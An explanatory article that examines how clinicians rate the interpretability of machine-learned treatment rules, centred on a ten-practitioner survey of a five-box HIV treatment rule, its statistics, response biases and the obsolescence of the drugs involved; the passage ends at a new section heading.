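# How clinicians judge the interpretability of learned treatment rules, and what their judgements show

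## Learned treatment rules and the meanings of "interpretable"

A learned treatment rule is a rule for choosing a patient's treatment that a computer program works out from the records of earlier patients. It may recommend one of two drug regimens for HIV, surgery or a catheter procedure for a narrowed heart valve, or a dose of fluid for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors will usually want to see how a rule arrives at its recommendation before acting on it, so many researchers have designed methods that produce rules short enough to read, which they call interpretable. To support that claim, some show the rules to clinicians and report their judgements.

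Those reports are hard to compare because "interpretable" can mean that the rule is short, that clinicians find it clear, that they can use it correctly, or that it accurately describes the program behind the recommendation. A rule can have any one of these properties without the others.

### Where the rules come from

A treatment policy is a function that takes a patient's characteristics and returns a treatment. A policy written out as readable conditions is a treatment rule. The standard measure of a policy's quality is the policy value, the average outcome expected if doctors followed the policy for every patient. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, write it as V(π) = E[Y(π(X))], where X is the patient's characteristics, π(X) is the treatment the policy returns, and Y(t) is the outcome the patient would have under treatment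 t.

Y(t) is recorded only for the treatment a patient received. A patient who received drug A has a recorded outcome under A and none under B, so if a new policy picks B for that patient, no record shows what would have happened. A randomised trial of the policy would help, but nobody can run a trial of every candidate that a program produces, and some candidates would be dangerous to try. Researchers therefore learn policies from records of treatments already given, which is called off-policy learning, and they must also estimate the policy value from the same kind of records.

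One way to estimate it is to fill in the missing outcomes with a prediction model. Stoumpou, Tysarowski and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable AI Tool for SAVR vs TAVR*, did this for open surgery and a catheter procedure, two ways of replacing a narrowed aortic valve. They trained one mortality model on the surgical patients and another on the catheter patients, then searched for a decision tree that minimised predicted deaths within five years. At the hospital that supplied the training data, the tree's recommendation matched the real decision for 50% of patients. The estimated 20.3% reduction in five-year mortality depends on predicted outcomes for the other half, who did not receive the treatment the tree recommended.

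Another common method reweights the patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done. Suppose that of 100 similar patients, 80 received drug A and 20 received drug B. To estimate the value of giving all of them B, the method counts each of the 20 five times. This works tolerably for a single decision but can quickly become unreliable for a sequence of decisions. If a doctor matches the policy with probability one half at each of six steps, only one patient in 64 is treated as the policy recommends throughout, and that patient counts 64 times. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) describes how, in medical records, few patients keep any weight and the estimates vary widely.

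A low effective sample size is a useful warning sign. It is calculated as (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each patient's weight. Four patients of weight 1 give an effective sample size of 4, while weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06. In the stroke registry used in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), 44,894 patients give an effective sample size of 93.6.

Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, ran into the same problem with sepsis, and one of their estimates was far off. They scored each survivor at +100 and each death at −100. The doctors' actual treatment scored 71.6. A policy that picked doses at random had an estimated score of 97.9, which would mean that about 99 in 100 patients survive random dosing. That estimate rested on an effective sample of 1.6 patients. They propose staying close to existing practice, using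 a readable tree that recommends the most common treatment for each group of patients. The tree scored 74.1, on an effective sample of 64.

Tschernutter and colleagues list three further assumptions that any such estimate needs:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatment the patient received.
- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each treatment.
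- Strong ignorability: among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the doctor's choice had nothing to do with how the patient would have fared.

We cannot confirm the last of these from the records alone. If doctors gave the gentler drug to patients who looked frail, and nobody recorded the frailty, the gentler drug will look worse than it is.

A human reader might notice problems that a model's accuracy on past records does not reveal. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment, but using the model for triage would have steered them away from that treatment. A doctor who can see "asthma lowers risk" in the model is likely to object. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable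 Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues more generally that people need explanations when the formal objective leaves something out, as when a system optimises cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment.

### One decision in four forms

Suppose the decision to give a drug depends on three facts: whether the patient's kidneys work normally, whether the patient is under 60, and whether the symptoms are severe. The invented policy below gives the drug to patients whose kidneys work normally and who are under 60, have severe symptoms, or both. All four versions of the policy lead to the same decision for every patient.

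| Form | The policy written out |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Kidneys normal? If no, no drug. If yes: under 60? If yes, drug. If no: severe symptoms? If yes, drug; if no, no drug. |
| If-then list | IF kidneys impaired, THEN no drug. ELSE IF under 60, THEN drug. ELSE IF severe symptoms, THEN drug. ELSE no drug. |
| Weighted score | Normal kidneys: 2 points. Under 60: 1 point. Severe symptoms: 1 point. Give the drug at 3 points or more. |
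| OR-of-ANDs rule | Give the drug IF (kidneys normal AND under 60) OR (kidneys normal AND severe symptoms). Otherwise no drug. |

A reader follows the tree from the top, one question at a time, and reads the list from its first line until a condition fits. Order matters in the list, since the line about patients under 60 is safe only because the line above it already covers patients with impaired kidneys. The score requires arithmetic, and it takes a moment to notice that a patient with impaired kidneys can never reach 3 points. The reader can check each bracket of the OR-of-ANDs rule separately, but it repeats the kidney condition.

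When the rule uses measurements instead of yes-or-no facts, each bracket describes a box in the space of patients, for instance age up to 40 and weight up to 80 kg. Tschernutter and colleagues, who showed practitioners a rule of this kind for HIV treatment, search for the best set of boxes and cap how many the rule may use, which keeps it readable. They prove that enough boxes can approximate practically any policy as closely as one likes.

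A policy tree, as *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) defines it, splits people into groups to maximise the policy value, whereas an ordinary decision tree in machine learning splits them to predict an outcome well. More recently, Zhong and Wang (2026), in *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, grow one tree per stage of treatment and weight the outcomes by the patient's preferences, while *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) optimises trees under operational constraints. Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*, work on remote care for young people with type 1 diabetes.

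A neural network could make the same drug decision. It would multiply the three facts by learned weights, add the products, pass the sums through further layers and return a number. A network for a real clinical problem may contain many thousands of weights. A doctor can see its recommendation but has no practical way to trace how the network calculated it.

One response is distillation, which trains a decision tree to copy the choices a network makes on many cases. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) applied the idea to control problems, with safety checks in mind. Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, applied it to sepsis and obtained shallow trees that agree with the networks they copy at least 99.8% of the time.

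A distilled tree looks just like a tree learned directly from patient records. It is the policy if the hospital uses it to make recommendations, but if the hospital runs the network and shows doctors the tree, the tree is a post-hoc explanation. Such an explanation is an account of the model's output that a separate method produces after training, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

### Four properties behind the word

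Lipton observed in 2016 that many papers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. For treatment rules, it helps to distinguish four properties.

The form of the model covers whatever one can count or check without asking anyone, such as the number of conditions or the depth of the tree. Lipton's strictest test is whether a person can work through every calculation from the input in reasonable time. A tree can fail this test. Outside medicine, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports distilled trees 15 levels deep, with about 1,800 internal nodes each. Lipton notes that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

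Some researchers define interpretability by the shape of a rule instead of its size. In *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, Garcia, Steimle and colleagues call a blood-pressure policy interpretable if treatment never becomes less intense as the patient's health worsens. They impose this restriction because the optimal policy without it sometimes treated healthier patients more aggressively than sicker ones, and they found that the restriction reduced the health benefit only slightly. Their definition is close to plausibility, which is a rule's agreement with what clinicians already believe about medicine.

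Perceived interpretability is how understandable a person says a rule or explanation is, in a rating, ranking or comment. Measured understanding is how well a person answers questions about the rule that have right answers. Fidelity is the fraction of test cases on which the displayed rule or explanation agrees with the model that makes the recommendation. A rule that itself makes the recommendations has perfect fidelity by definition.

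A rule can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, a tree might have only three questions but be a poor approximation of the network it was meant to copy. Its first question might be whether "component 4", a blend of thirty laboratory values, exceeds 0.7. The tree is compact, but a doctor at the bedside could not answer that question and would hardly call the tree clear. Even a doctor who worked through it would come away with a false idea of the network.

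For perceived interpretability alone, the nearest real case is in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), where users reported satisfaction with placebic explanations, which have the look of an explanation and no useful content. Such text contains no rule, so it has neither form nor fidelity to speak of, and satisfaction was only weakly related to performance on tests. (Satisfaction is a slightly different thing from a claim to understand, but questionnaires often treat them alike.)

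Experience with a system can improve people's scores on tests of understanding. A nurse who has watched a black-box alarm for years may predict it well and still say they don't know how it works. Waterschoot and Tintarev (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, found a partial parallel among 271 lay people who studied a program that recommends restaurants to groups. Participants who saw only ratings and past recommendations, with no explanation, correctly predicted 73% of new recommendations, compared with 81% for those given a written explanation and 74% for those given text and a chart. Across all the tests combined, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

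Fidelity alone is the easiest to produce. A printout of every weight in a network describes the model perfectly, but nobody can understand it.

How often these properties differ in practice is an empirical question. For studies of clinicians, the most important distinction is between perceived interpretability and measured understanding, because ratings are much easier to collect than test answers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), five rating items correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but weakly with participants' accuracy in predicting the AI's decisions (.24 at most). Participants in Waterschoot and Tintarev's experiment rated their own understanding lower after taking the test than before it, which suggests that the earlier ratings partly reflected untested confidence.

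Some evidence points the other way. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave online workers OR-of-ANDs rules for prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens, a setting about which nobody has prior knowledge. The workers' ratings of difficulty largely matched the time they took. Longer rules and newly defined concepts slowed them down and were rated as harder. Lage and colleagues caution that people whose pay depends on speed may simply dislike slow tasks. The effects of rule complexity on accuracy were unclear.

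### How researchers test for it

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, the most demanding, experts do the real task or a shortened version of it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the researchers check whether the explanation improves the work. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They are often lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people; the researcher counts nodes or conditions and treats the count as a stand-in for interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated the stand-in.

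Asking doctors to rate a printed rule on a scale does not fit neatly into any of these levels. Doctors are experts, but rating rules is not part of their work, and they can rate a rule highly without being able to apply it.

The usual instruments are easiest to grasp with the invented drug policy:

- Rating scale: the doctor marks agreement with a statement such as "I can predict how the model will behave", an item that Waterschoot and Tintarev used.
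- Forced choice: the doctor sees the tree and the weighted score side by side and picks the better one.
- Forward prediction: a patient is 70, with normal kidneys and mild symptoms. What does the rule recommend? (No drug.)
- Counterfactual question: which single change in that patient would lead to the drug? (Severe symptoms, or an age under 60.)
- Error detection: the screen shows "drug" for a 45-year-old with impaired kidneys. Does that follow from the rule? (It does not.)
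- Decision with and without the aid: doctors choose treatments for some cases with the recommendation in view and for comparable cases without it, and the researchers compare the quality of the choices.

Rating scales and forced choices record perceived interpretability, while forward prediction, counterfactual questions and error detection measure understanding. Scores on these last three tasks are not interchangeable. In the restaurant experiment, average accuracy was 52% to 54% on counterfactual questions, 73% to 81% on forward prediction and 82% to 91% on error detection. Part of the difference comes from guessing, which would be right half the time on error detection because it offered only two answers, whereas the other tasks offered four or more. Counterfactual questions still seem harder, since they took participants about twice as long as forward prediction, and Lage and colleagues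 also found lower accuracy on them.

Error detection of this sort shows whether people notice a departure from the rule, but doctors also have to notice when the rule is wrong for the patient. To test this, researchers have to include bad recommendations among the cases and count how often doctors follow them. Following a wrong recommendation when one could have recognised the error is over-reliance, and a doctor who answers every forward prediction question correctly may still over-rely on the rule.

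### What ten answers can settle

Clinicians' time is scarce, so a study may include only ten of them. Tschernutter and colleagues consulted ten practitioners about their HIV rule, and nine said they would consider using its treatment decisions. The share among practitioners in general could be quite different from 90%. To give a sense of how different, we can use a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that, over many repeated samples, would capture the true share at least 95% of the time.

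For nine yeses out of ten, the exact 95% interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. If the true share were at the lower end, a sample of ten would produce nine or more yeses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would be equally rare. Ninety yeses out of a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 82% to 95%. Nine out of ten is therefore decent evidence that more than half of practitioners would answer yes, but four in ten could still answer no.

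Even that reading assumes that the ten were a random sample of all practitioners. They would not be if they were volunteers interested in computing or acquaintances of the research team. Nor does any interval correct for a question that encourages people to answer yes.

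## Ten practitioners rate a rule for choosing HIV treatment

Tschernutter and colleagues developed a new way of learning treatment rules and emailed ten practitioners four questions to find out whether people in clinical practice found the results readable. In response to the last question, nine of the ten said they would consider using the HIV rule. The researchers printed the whole questionnaire and all ten sets of answers in an appendix, so readers can check what the respondents saw and compare their ratings.

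### Covering patients with boxes

Each box sets a lower and an upper limit on every characteristic, and a patient is inside it only if all their values fall within those limits. The policy gives one treatment to patients inside at least one of the chosen boxes and the other treatment to everyone else. The user sets M, the maximum number of boxes, and each box becomes one line of the printed rule.

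To choose the boxes, the program first gives every past patient a weight ψ, which estimates how much worse that patient would have done on the other treatment. It then looks for the policy π that minimises

(1/n) Σ ψᵢ · I(Tᵢ ≠ π(Xᵢ)).

Here n is the number of patients, Tᵢ is the treatment patient i received, and I(…) equals 1 if the policy disagrees with that treatment and 0 if it agrees. Suppose one patient received drug A alone but would probably have done 30 points better with drug B added. That patient has a weight of −30. Another patient on drug A would have done 20 points worse with B added, and so has a weight of +20. If a box for "add B" contains both patients, the sum falls by 10, so the box is worth including unless another box contains the first patient but not the second.

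The weights come from a doubly robust estimate, which combines outcome prediction with reweighting. With enough data, the estimate is accurate if either the prediction model or the estimated treatment probabilities are correct.

The program only needs to consider the tightest box around each possible group of patients, but 1,056 patients form 2¹⁰⁵⁶ groups, a number with 318 digits. It therefore starts with a small collection of boxes and solves an easier version of the problem, in which it may use a fraction of a box. It looks for a box outside the collection that would improve the solution, adds it, and repeats until no such box exists. If the solution still contains a fractional box, the program splits the problem into two versions, one that must include that box and one that must exclude it. A complete run would find the best set of boxes for the data, but Tschernutter and colleagues stop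 after 50 of these rounds. They recommend the method for about 1,000 patients and fewer than 15 characteristics.

Clinicians can choose M directly or decide how large a loss they would accept for each line removed. They might, for example, accept a loss of 25 CD4 cells (the immune cells that HIV destroys) per cubic millimetre of blood, averaged over all patients.

### The rule the practitioners saw

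The data came from ACTG 175, a trial of HIV treatments in people with CD4 counts between 200 and 500. Tschernutter and colleagues used the 1,056 patients who received either zidovudine alone or zidovudine with zalcitabine. The outcome was the rise in CD4 count after 20 weeks. The trial assigned treatments at random, so doctors' unrecorded reasons for choosing a drug could not distort the results.

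The program had 12 characteristics to work with: age, weight, gender, race, homosexual activity, intravenous drug use, haemophilia, symptoms, earlier HIV treatment, CD4 count, CD8 count (another type of immune cell) and the Karnofsky score, which grades from 0 to 100 how well a patient manages daily life. With M set to 5, it returned a rule that gives the combination to any patient who fits one of these five lines and zidovudine alone to everyone else:

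| Line | Age | Weight (kg) | CD4 | Karnofsky | CD8 | Also required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13–62 | 47.8–87.09 | 122–411 | 90–100 | 116–2130 | |
| 2 | 25–54 | 49.44–111.13 | 437–771 | 80–100 | 1059–2739 | no drug use, no haemophilia |
| 3 | 23–40 | 52.39–83.0 | 450–630 | 90–100 | 370–978 | |
| 4 | 17–43 | 92.7–149.0 | 143–770 | 80–100 | 418–3190 | |
| 5 | 31–66 | 81.8–89.81 | 415–663 | 90–100 | 752–2248 | no drug use |

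The practitioners saw the same limits in a flow chart, with the conditions in each line joined by AND. The five lines hold 25 ranges, each with two limits, and three yes-or-no conditions, for a total of 53 limits. A reader rarely has to check them all, because one failed condition rules out a line.

Tschernutter and colleagues argue that a tree would need far more space to express such a policy. They calculate that five boxes on 12 characteristics require, in the worst case, a tree 2 × 12 × 5 = 120 levels deep. The rule above needs at most 53 levels because it leaves out five of the characteristics, but a tree anywhere near that depth would still be unreadable.

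### The email

Tschernutter and colleagues asked the practitioners to spend five minutes on a survey about a "novel" AI method. They said that, unlike earlier research, their method aimed to give recommendations that were both interpretable and accurate. A black-box system, they explained, would recommend a treatment for Alice, aged 25, without showing whether her age or gender had affected the choice. They added that existing interpretable systems, such as scores and decision trees, had no theoretical guarantee of capturing complicated relationships between patients and treatments.

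After a short description of the trial came three systems, in the same order for everyone:

- The five-line rule, headed "Our 'new' artificial intelligence". The researchers called it a simple flow chart and worked through two patients, a 70-year-old who would receive zidovudine alone and a 20-year-old who would receive the combination.
- A linear eligibility score. The doctor multiplies age by 0.0262, weight by 0.0075 and so on, adds up the results, and gives the combination if the total is zero or more.
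- A decision tree, described as a simple structure to follow from top to bottom.

Neither the score nor the tree came with a worked patient.

Respondents then rated how interpretable they found the logic of each system, from 0 ("black box") through 5 (neutral) to 10 ("fully transparent"). The fourth question, answered yes or no, asked whether they would consider using treatment recommendations "when presented through our 'new' artificial intelligence". None of the four questions had a right answer. Respondents replied by email, so the researchers could see who gave each answer.

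The two ends of the scale do not fit together well. The email defined a black box as a system that reveals nothing about how it reached a recommendation. All three systems reveal everything, so on a literal reading each deserves a 10. Yet two doctors gave the linear score a 3, even though anyone willing to do the arithmetic can see how it works. They were probably rating how easy the system was to follow, or how medically sensible it looked. Other doctors may have used the same numbers to mean something else.

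The rating questions also differ slightly in wording. The first is about "our 'new' artificial intelligence", a specific system, while the other two are about "linear eligibility scores" and "decision trees" in general. A doctor who likes decision trees could have rated them highly without studying the one in the email.

### Ratings of the three systems

The ten answers, which Tschernutter and colleagues list one by one, give the following averages:

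| System | Mean | Median | Range | Rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New five-line rule | 7.0 | 7 | 4–9 | 9 of 10 |
| Linear score | 5.6 | 5 | 3–9 | 4 of 10 |
| Decision tree | 8.2 | 8 | 7–9 | 10 of 10 |

In the main text, the researchers count any rating above 5 as a judgement that the rule is interpretable, and they report that all but one practitioner rated it that high. The abstract describes this result as clinical experts rating the policies "highly interpretable". Neither passage gives the tree's ratings. The tree did better by the same count, since all ten practitioners rated it above 5.

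In the appendix, the researchers make a weaker claim, that the new rule is "largely on par" with the two older systems, with a slight preference for trees. Even that overstates how well the new rule did. Eight of the ten practitioners rated the tree higher, one rated the new rule higher and one gave both a 9. If practitioners in general had no preference, a split at least as uneven as eight to one would occur only about 4% of the time. The new rule's lead over the linear score is less certain. Seven practitioners preferred the new rule and two the score, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

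Nine of the ten practitioners rated the new rule above 5, and nine were willing to use the system, but they were not the same nine. A doctor in private practice gave the rule a 4, its lowest rating, but was willing to use it. The only practitioner who said no was a hospital doctor who had given it a 6. For at least these two, finding the rule clear and being willing to use it were separate matters.

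Seven respondents called themselves medical doctors without naming a specialty, two were pharmacists and one was a radiology specialist. Five worked in Germany, three in Switzerland and two in Sweden. None identified themselves as an HIV specialist. The researchers do not describe how they found the ten or how many others they asked, so the uncertainty is at least as large as the wide interval given earlier for nine yeses out of ten.

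### Does the new rule treat patients better?

A slightly less readable rule could still be the better choice if it led to better treatment, as Tschernutter and colleagues argue in principle. They also report policy values for the trial data, estimated with the formula given earlier. Each value estimates how the average outcome would change if the policy replaced the trial's random assignments. Lower values are better, and negative values mean improvement.

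| Method | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (M = number of boxes) | −0.0353 | −0.0433 | −0.0540 |
| Decision tree (M = number of levels) | −0.0326 | −0.0326 | −0.0349 |

The linear score reached −0.0021 and a neural network −0.0340. On paper the five-line rule wins comfortably, even against the network.

The box method's lead may be smaller than it looks. The method searches directly for the policy that minimises this formula, so allowing more boxes should lower the figure on the patients used for learning, whether or not the extra boxes reflect a real pattern. The researchers report neither a test on separate patients nor margins of error. In one of their simulations, where the best policy was simple, the method began to fit noise once M exceeded 3. A neural network is flexible enough to copy the five-line rule almost exactly, so its worse figure may only mean that stopping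 its training early prevented this kind of overfitting, as the researchers intended.

The size of the gain is also hard to picture. The figures must be on a rescaled outcome, since a twentieth of one CD4 cell would mean nothing, but the researchers do not convert them back into cells. They also leave out the simplest comparison, giving everyone the combination. According to NIAID's *ACTG 175, CPCRA 007 Trial Results Published* (1996), an announcement from the US institute that supported the trial, the combination was better than zidovudine alone at preventing a decline in CD4 counts, AIDS or death, counted as a single outcome. Giving it to everyone would therefore probably improve on random assignment. A linear score can express that policy, so a figure as close to zero as −0.0021 suggests that the program fitted the score badly.

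In the table, a single box scored −0.0353, about the same as a five-level tree. It would fit on one line, and doctors might well have found it easier to read than the rule they were sent. The survey included no shorter version, so it cannot show how much each extra line reduces clarity.

The simulations provide better evidence for the method because the researchers knew the best policy. In the main simulation, the right treatment depended on the sign of the product of four characteristics. The box method came closer to the best policy than trees, lists or linear scores, and with enough boxes it matched the neural network. A four-level tree could express this policy exactly, but the usual way of growing a tree fails to find it. That method adds one question at a time, and here no single question helps until the others are in place. When the researchers simplified the problem to two characteristics,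 a decision list outperformed the boxes.

This matters for the survey because the email said that trees come without theoretical guarantees. It did not add that trees, too, can in theory approximate any policy, which Tschernutter and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. They attribute the missing guarantee to the shortcuts used in training.

### How the wording could have influenced the answers

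Study participants often work out what the researcher hopes to find, and some adjust their answers to fit. Psychologists call the cues that reveal the researcher's hopes demand characteristics. The cues in this survey were plain, because the senders identified one system as their own, called it new, explained what made it special and pointed out a weakness of its competitors.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how strong such effects can be. An interviewer in Bangalore played the same music video on two identical phones and mentioned that one used her new video player. Of 200 people, 103 preferred her phone, 41 the other, and 56 saw no difference. The effect was largest when a foreign interviewer spoke to rickshaw drivers through a translator, with 35 preferring the interviewer's phone and 7 the other. University students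 are a closer match for doctors answering academics, since they had about the same social standing as the interviewers. The students still favoured the interviewer's phone by 49 to 25.

In a second experiment, one of the two videos was visibly worse. One student in 50 preferred it when nobody claimed it, compared with ten in 50 when the interviewer said it was hers. Most students still judged by what they saw, but those ten either did not or were being polite.

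Labelling a product "new" can be enough to make people prefer it. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026), in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*, gave 48 people pairs of computer mice, keyboards, search engines and chatbots that worked identically, with one of each pair labelled "new" and the other "old". Up to 77% preferred the one labelled "new". The labels changed ratings much less, by at most 7.1% (for the search engines).

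If the label had the same effect on the practitioners, it would have added about half a point to a rating of 7. Without that effect, nine of the ten would still have rated the rule above 5, so the label alone is unlikely to explain the result. But the email also contained praise and criticism, and nobody has measured how much these added to the ratings. The answers to the yes/no question are even more open to bias, because the respondents were telling the inventors, by name, whether they would consider using the invention.

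The cues all favoured the new rule, which makes the preference for trees more believable. Eight practitioners rated the tree higher despite being told that trees lacked a guarantee the new system had, so politeness towards the researchers cannot explain the preference. The fixed order might partly explain it, because everyone saw the dense five-line rule first and the tree last, after the tedious arithmetic of the linear score. Shuffling the order would have settled the question, and blinding the survey would have hidden which system was the researchers' own.

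### A yes to treatments no longer in use

By 2022, when the study appeared, neither of the two treatments was a reasonable choice for a patient with HIV. Zalcitabine was no longer on sale. Its manufacturer, Roche (2006), told doctors that it would stop selling the drug by the end of that year and asked them not to start new patients on it. Roche added that treatment guidelines already advised against combining it with zidovudine. The drug may have left the market even earlier in Europe, where all ten respondents worked. The Irish regulator's entry, HPRA's *HIVID*, gives November 2005 as the date the drug's licence ended. Crowe and Mills, in *Zalcitabine*, know of no country that still uses it against HIV.

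Zidovudine is still used, but not as a treatment by itself. EATG's *EACS Guidelines 2025* reports that European guidelines recommend it intravenously, alongside other drugs, for women who learn during labour that they have HIV. Both zidovudine and zalcitabine are nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors, which block an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. The US *Guidelines for the Use of Antiretroviral Agents in HIV-1-Infected Adults and Adolescents* (2011) list treatment with only one or two such drugs among the regimens that doctors should never offer, and allow no exception for either. The virus quickly becomes resistant, and combinations of three or more drugs work better. A later US guideline page, *What Not to Use*, still advises against treatment with a single drug of this class.

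Whatever the rule recommended, the patient would have received a treatment that had been rejected in guidelines for more than a decade. This was not in the email. Tschernutter and colleagues presented the trial as an "example setting", and nobody was proposing to treat patients this way. The trial was a sensible choice for testing an algorithm, since random assignment makes the data unusually clean.

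However, it does limit what the nine yeses can mean. Some respondents may have taken the fourth question to ask whether they would consider recommendations presented as a flow chart like this one, for whatever disease they treat. That is close to the question's literal wording, and a yes to it is reasonable. Others may have thought the question was about the HIV rule itself, and approved it without realising, or without considering, that the treatments were obsolete. Neither reading supports the main text's statement that nine out of ten would consider using "our treatment decisions" in practice.

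A specialist might also have objected that the rule ignores earlier treatment. In the trial's results on AIDS and death, as NIAID summarised them, adding zalcitabine appeared to help only patients who had never taken HIV drugs before, and 57% of the participants had taken them. Earlier treatment was among the 12 characteristics available to the program, but none of the rule's five lines mentions it. The omission is not necessarily a mistake, because the program was maximising CD4 counts at 20 weeks, while the trial followed patients for a median of 143 weeks. Still, a readable rule is supposed to let doctors notice such omissions. Tschernutter and colleagues argue that practitioners can compare such rules with their medical knowledge, but no question in their survey invited respondents to do so.

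### The case for asking anyway

The survey takes up one paragraph of a paper whose main contribution is an algorithm and its proofs. Many researchers call their rules interpretable because of their form, without asking any clinicians. Tschernutter and colleagues asked clinicians and published the individual answers, including those that favoured a competitor. Every criticism of the ratings made here relies on those published answers.

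Ratings are also a reasonable first check on a format, and they take each respondent five minutes. The linear score more or less failed this check. Six of the ten practitioners gave it 5 or less, even though researchers in the field routinely class such scores as interpretable. If the five-line rule had received similar ratings, the researchers would have had good reason to redesign it before spending money on a longer study. A pharmacist or a radiologist can also judge whether a flow chart looks manageable without expertise in HIV.

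This defence covers the claim that most of the ten found the format acceptable, which the ratings support, but not the claim that practitioners "understand which treatment is chosen when", which was the researchers' stated goal in the email. The researchers could have tested understanding with little extra effort, because the email already described a 20-year-old patient, listed the relevant measurements and gave the rule's recommendation. Asking practitioners for the recommendation instead of supplying it would have turned the example into a forward prediction question, with answers that could be checked against the rule.

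## Testing the HIV rule on individual patients

Anyone with the printed rule can set a forward prediction question and check the answer. The table repeats the five lines that the ten practitioners received. A patient who fits any line gets zidovudine with zalcitabine, and everyone else gets zidovudine alone. The worked patients and test questions in this section are original to this reference.

| Line | Age | Weight (kg) | CD4 | Karnofsky | CD8 | Also required |
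|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13–62 | 47.8–87.09 | 122–411 | 90–100 | 116–2130 | |
| 2 | 25–54 | 49.44–111.13 | 437–771 | 80–100 | 1059–2739 | no drug use, no haemophilia |
| 3 | 23–40 | 52.39–83.0 | 450–630 | 90–100 | 370–978 | |
| 4 | 17–43 | 92.7–149.0 | 143–770 | 80–100 | 418–3190 | |
| 5 | 31–66 | 81.8–89.81 | 415–663 | 90–100 | 752–2248 | no drug use |

Consider a 30-year-old who weighs 70 kg, with a Karnofsky score of 100 and a CD8 count of 900, and a 40-year-old with a CD4 count of 300, a CD8 count of 800 and a Karnofsky score of 90. Changing one measurement in each gives these recommendations:

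| Patient | Measurement | Line that applies | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | CD4 400 | 1 | Combination |
| 30-year-old | CD4 430 | none | Zidovudine alone |
| 30-year-old | CD4 500 | 3 | Combination |
| 40-year-old | 87 kg | 1 | Combination |
| 40-year-old | 90 kg | none | Zidovudine alone |
| 40-year-old | 93 kg | 4 | Combination |

At a CD4 count of 430, the 30-year-old is above the limit of line 1 and below the ranges of lines 2 and 3. Line 4 is for much heavier patients, and line 5 is for patients who are both older and heavier. This patient gets the combination at CD4 counts from 122 to 411, zidovudine alone from 412 to 449, the combination again from 450 to 630, and zidovudine alone above that. The 40-year-old gets zidovudine alone at weights above 87.09 kg and below 92.7 kg.

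These are ordinary patients for the trial. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) reports that participants who received the combination had an average CD4 count of 353 (standard deviation 116) and an average weight of 74.7 kg (standard deviation 13.2). Every CD4 count and weight in the examples is within one and a half standard deviations of those averages. The gap in CD4 counts also affects many kinds of patient, because nobody who weighs less than 81.8 kg and has a count between 412 and 436 can get the combination, whatever their other characteristics.

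### Where 87.09 kg comes from

The 87.09 kg limit comes from the trial data and matches no medical guideline. The program draws the tightest box around a group of past patients, so each limit is the smallest or largest value in that group. Somebody in the trial weighed 87.09 kg, which is 192 pounds. Three of the other weight limits, 49.44, 89.81 and 111.13 kg, also convert to whole pounds (109, 198 and 245), as expected for patients weighed on American scales.

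A gap between two boxes can arise because the patients in the gap seemed to do better on zidovudine alone. Suppose three otherwise similar patients weigh 87, 90 and 93 kg. The lightest and heaviest are each estimated to do 20 points better on the combination, and the middle one 30 points worse. A box around all three gains 10 points in total, while two boxes that leave out the middle patient gain 40. If the program can add another line, it will use two boxes.

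One patient's bad luck can therefore create a reversal. The weight ψ that Tschernutter and colleagues assign to each patient includes the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the probability of the treatment received. That probability was about one half in this trial, so the difference is roughly doubled. If a passing infection left a patient's CD4 count at 20 weeks 60 cells below the prediction, the weight would shift by about 120 cells.

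A gap can also mean that the trial had no patients there. The tightest box stops at its outermost patient, and anyone beyond it falls under "everyone else", for whom the rule recommends zidovudine alone. A doctor reading the rule cannot tell whether a recommendation is based on evidence or merely fills an empty space. The trial records are public, in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *AIDS Clinical Trials Group Study 175* (2023), so anyone could count the patients in each gap.

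Limits learned from this trial can also change with the sample. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2025), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, studied the same 1,056 patients and the same two treatments. They redrew the sample many times and fitted several kinds of model to each new sample. Their own method, a form of distillation, consistently used the same patient characteristics, while the other tree-based methods used different ones from sample to sample. The researchers did not test the box method.

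### Could a reversal be medically real?

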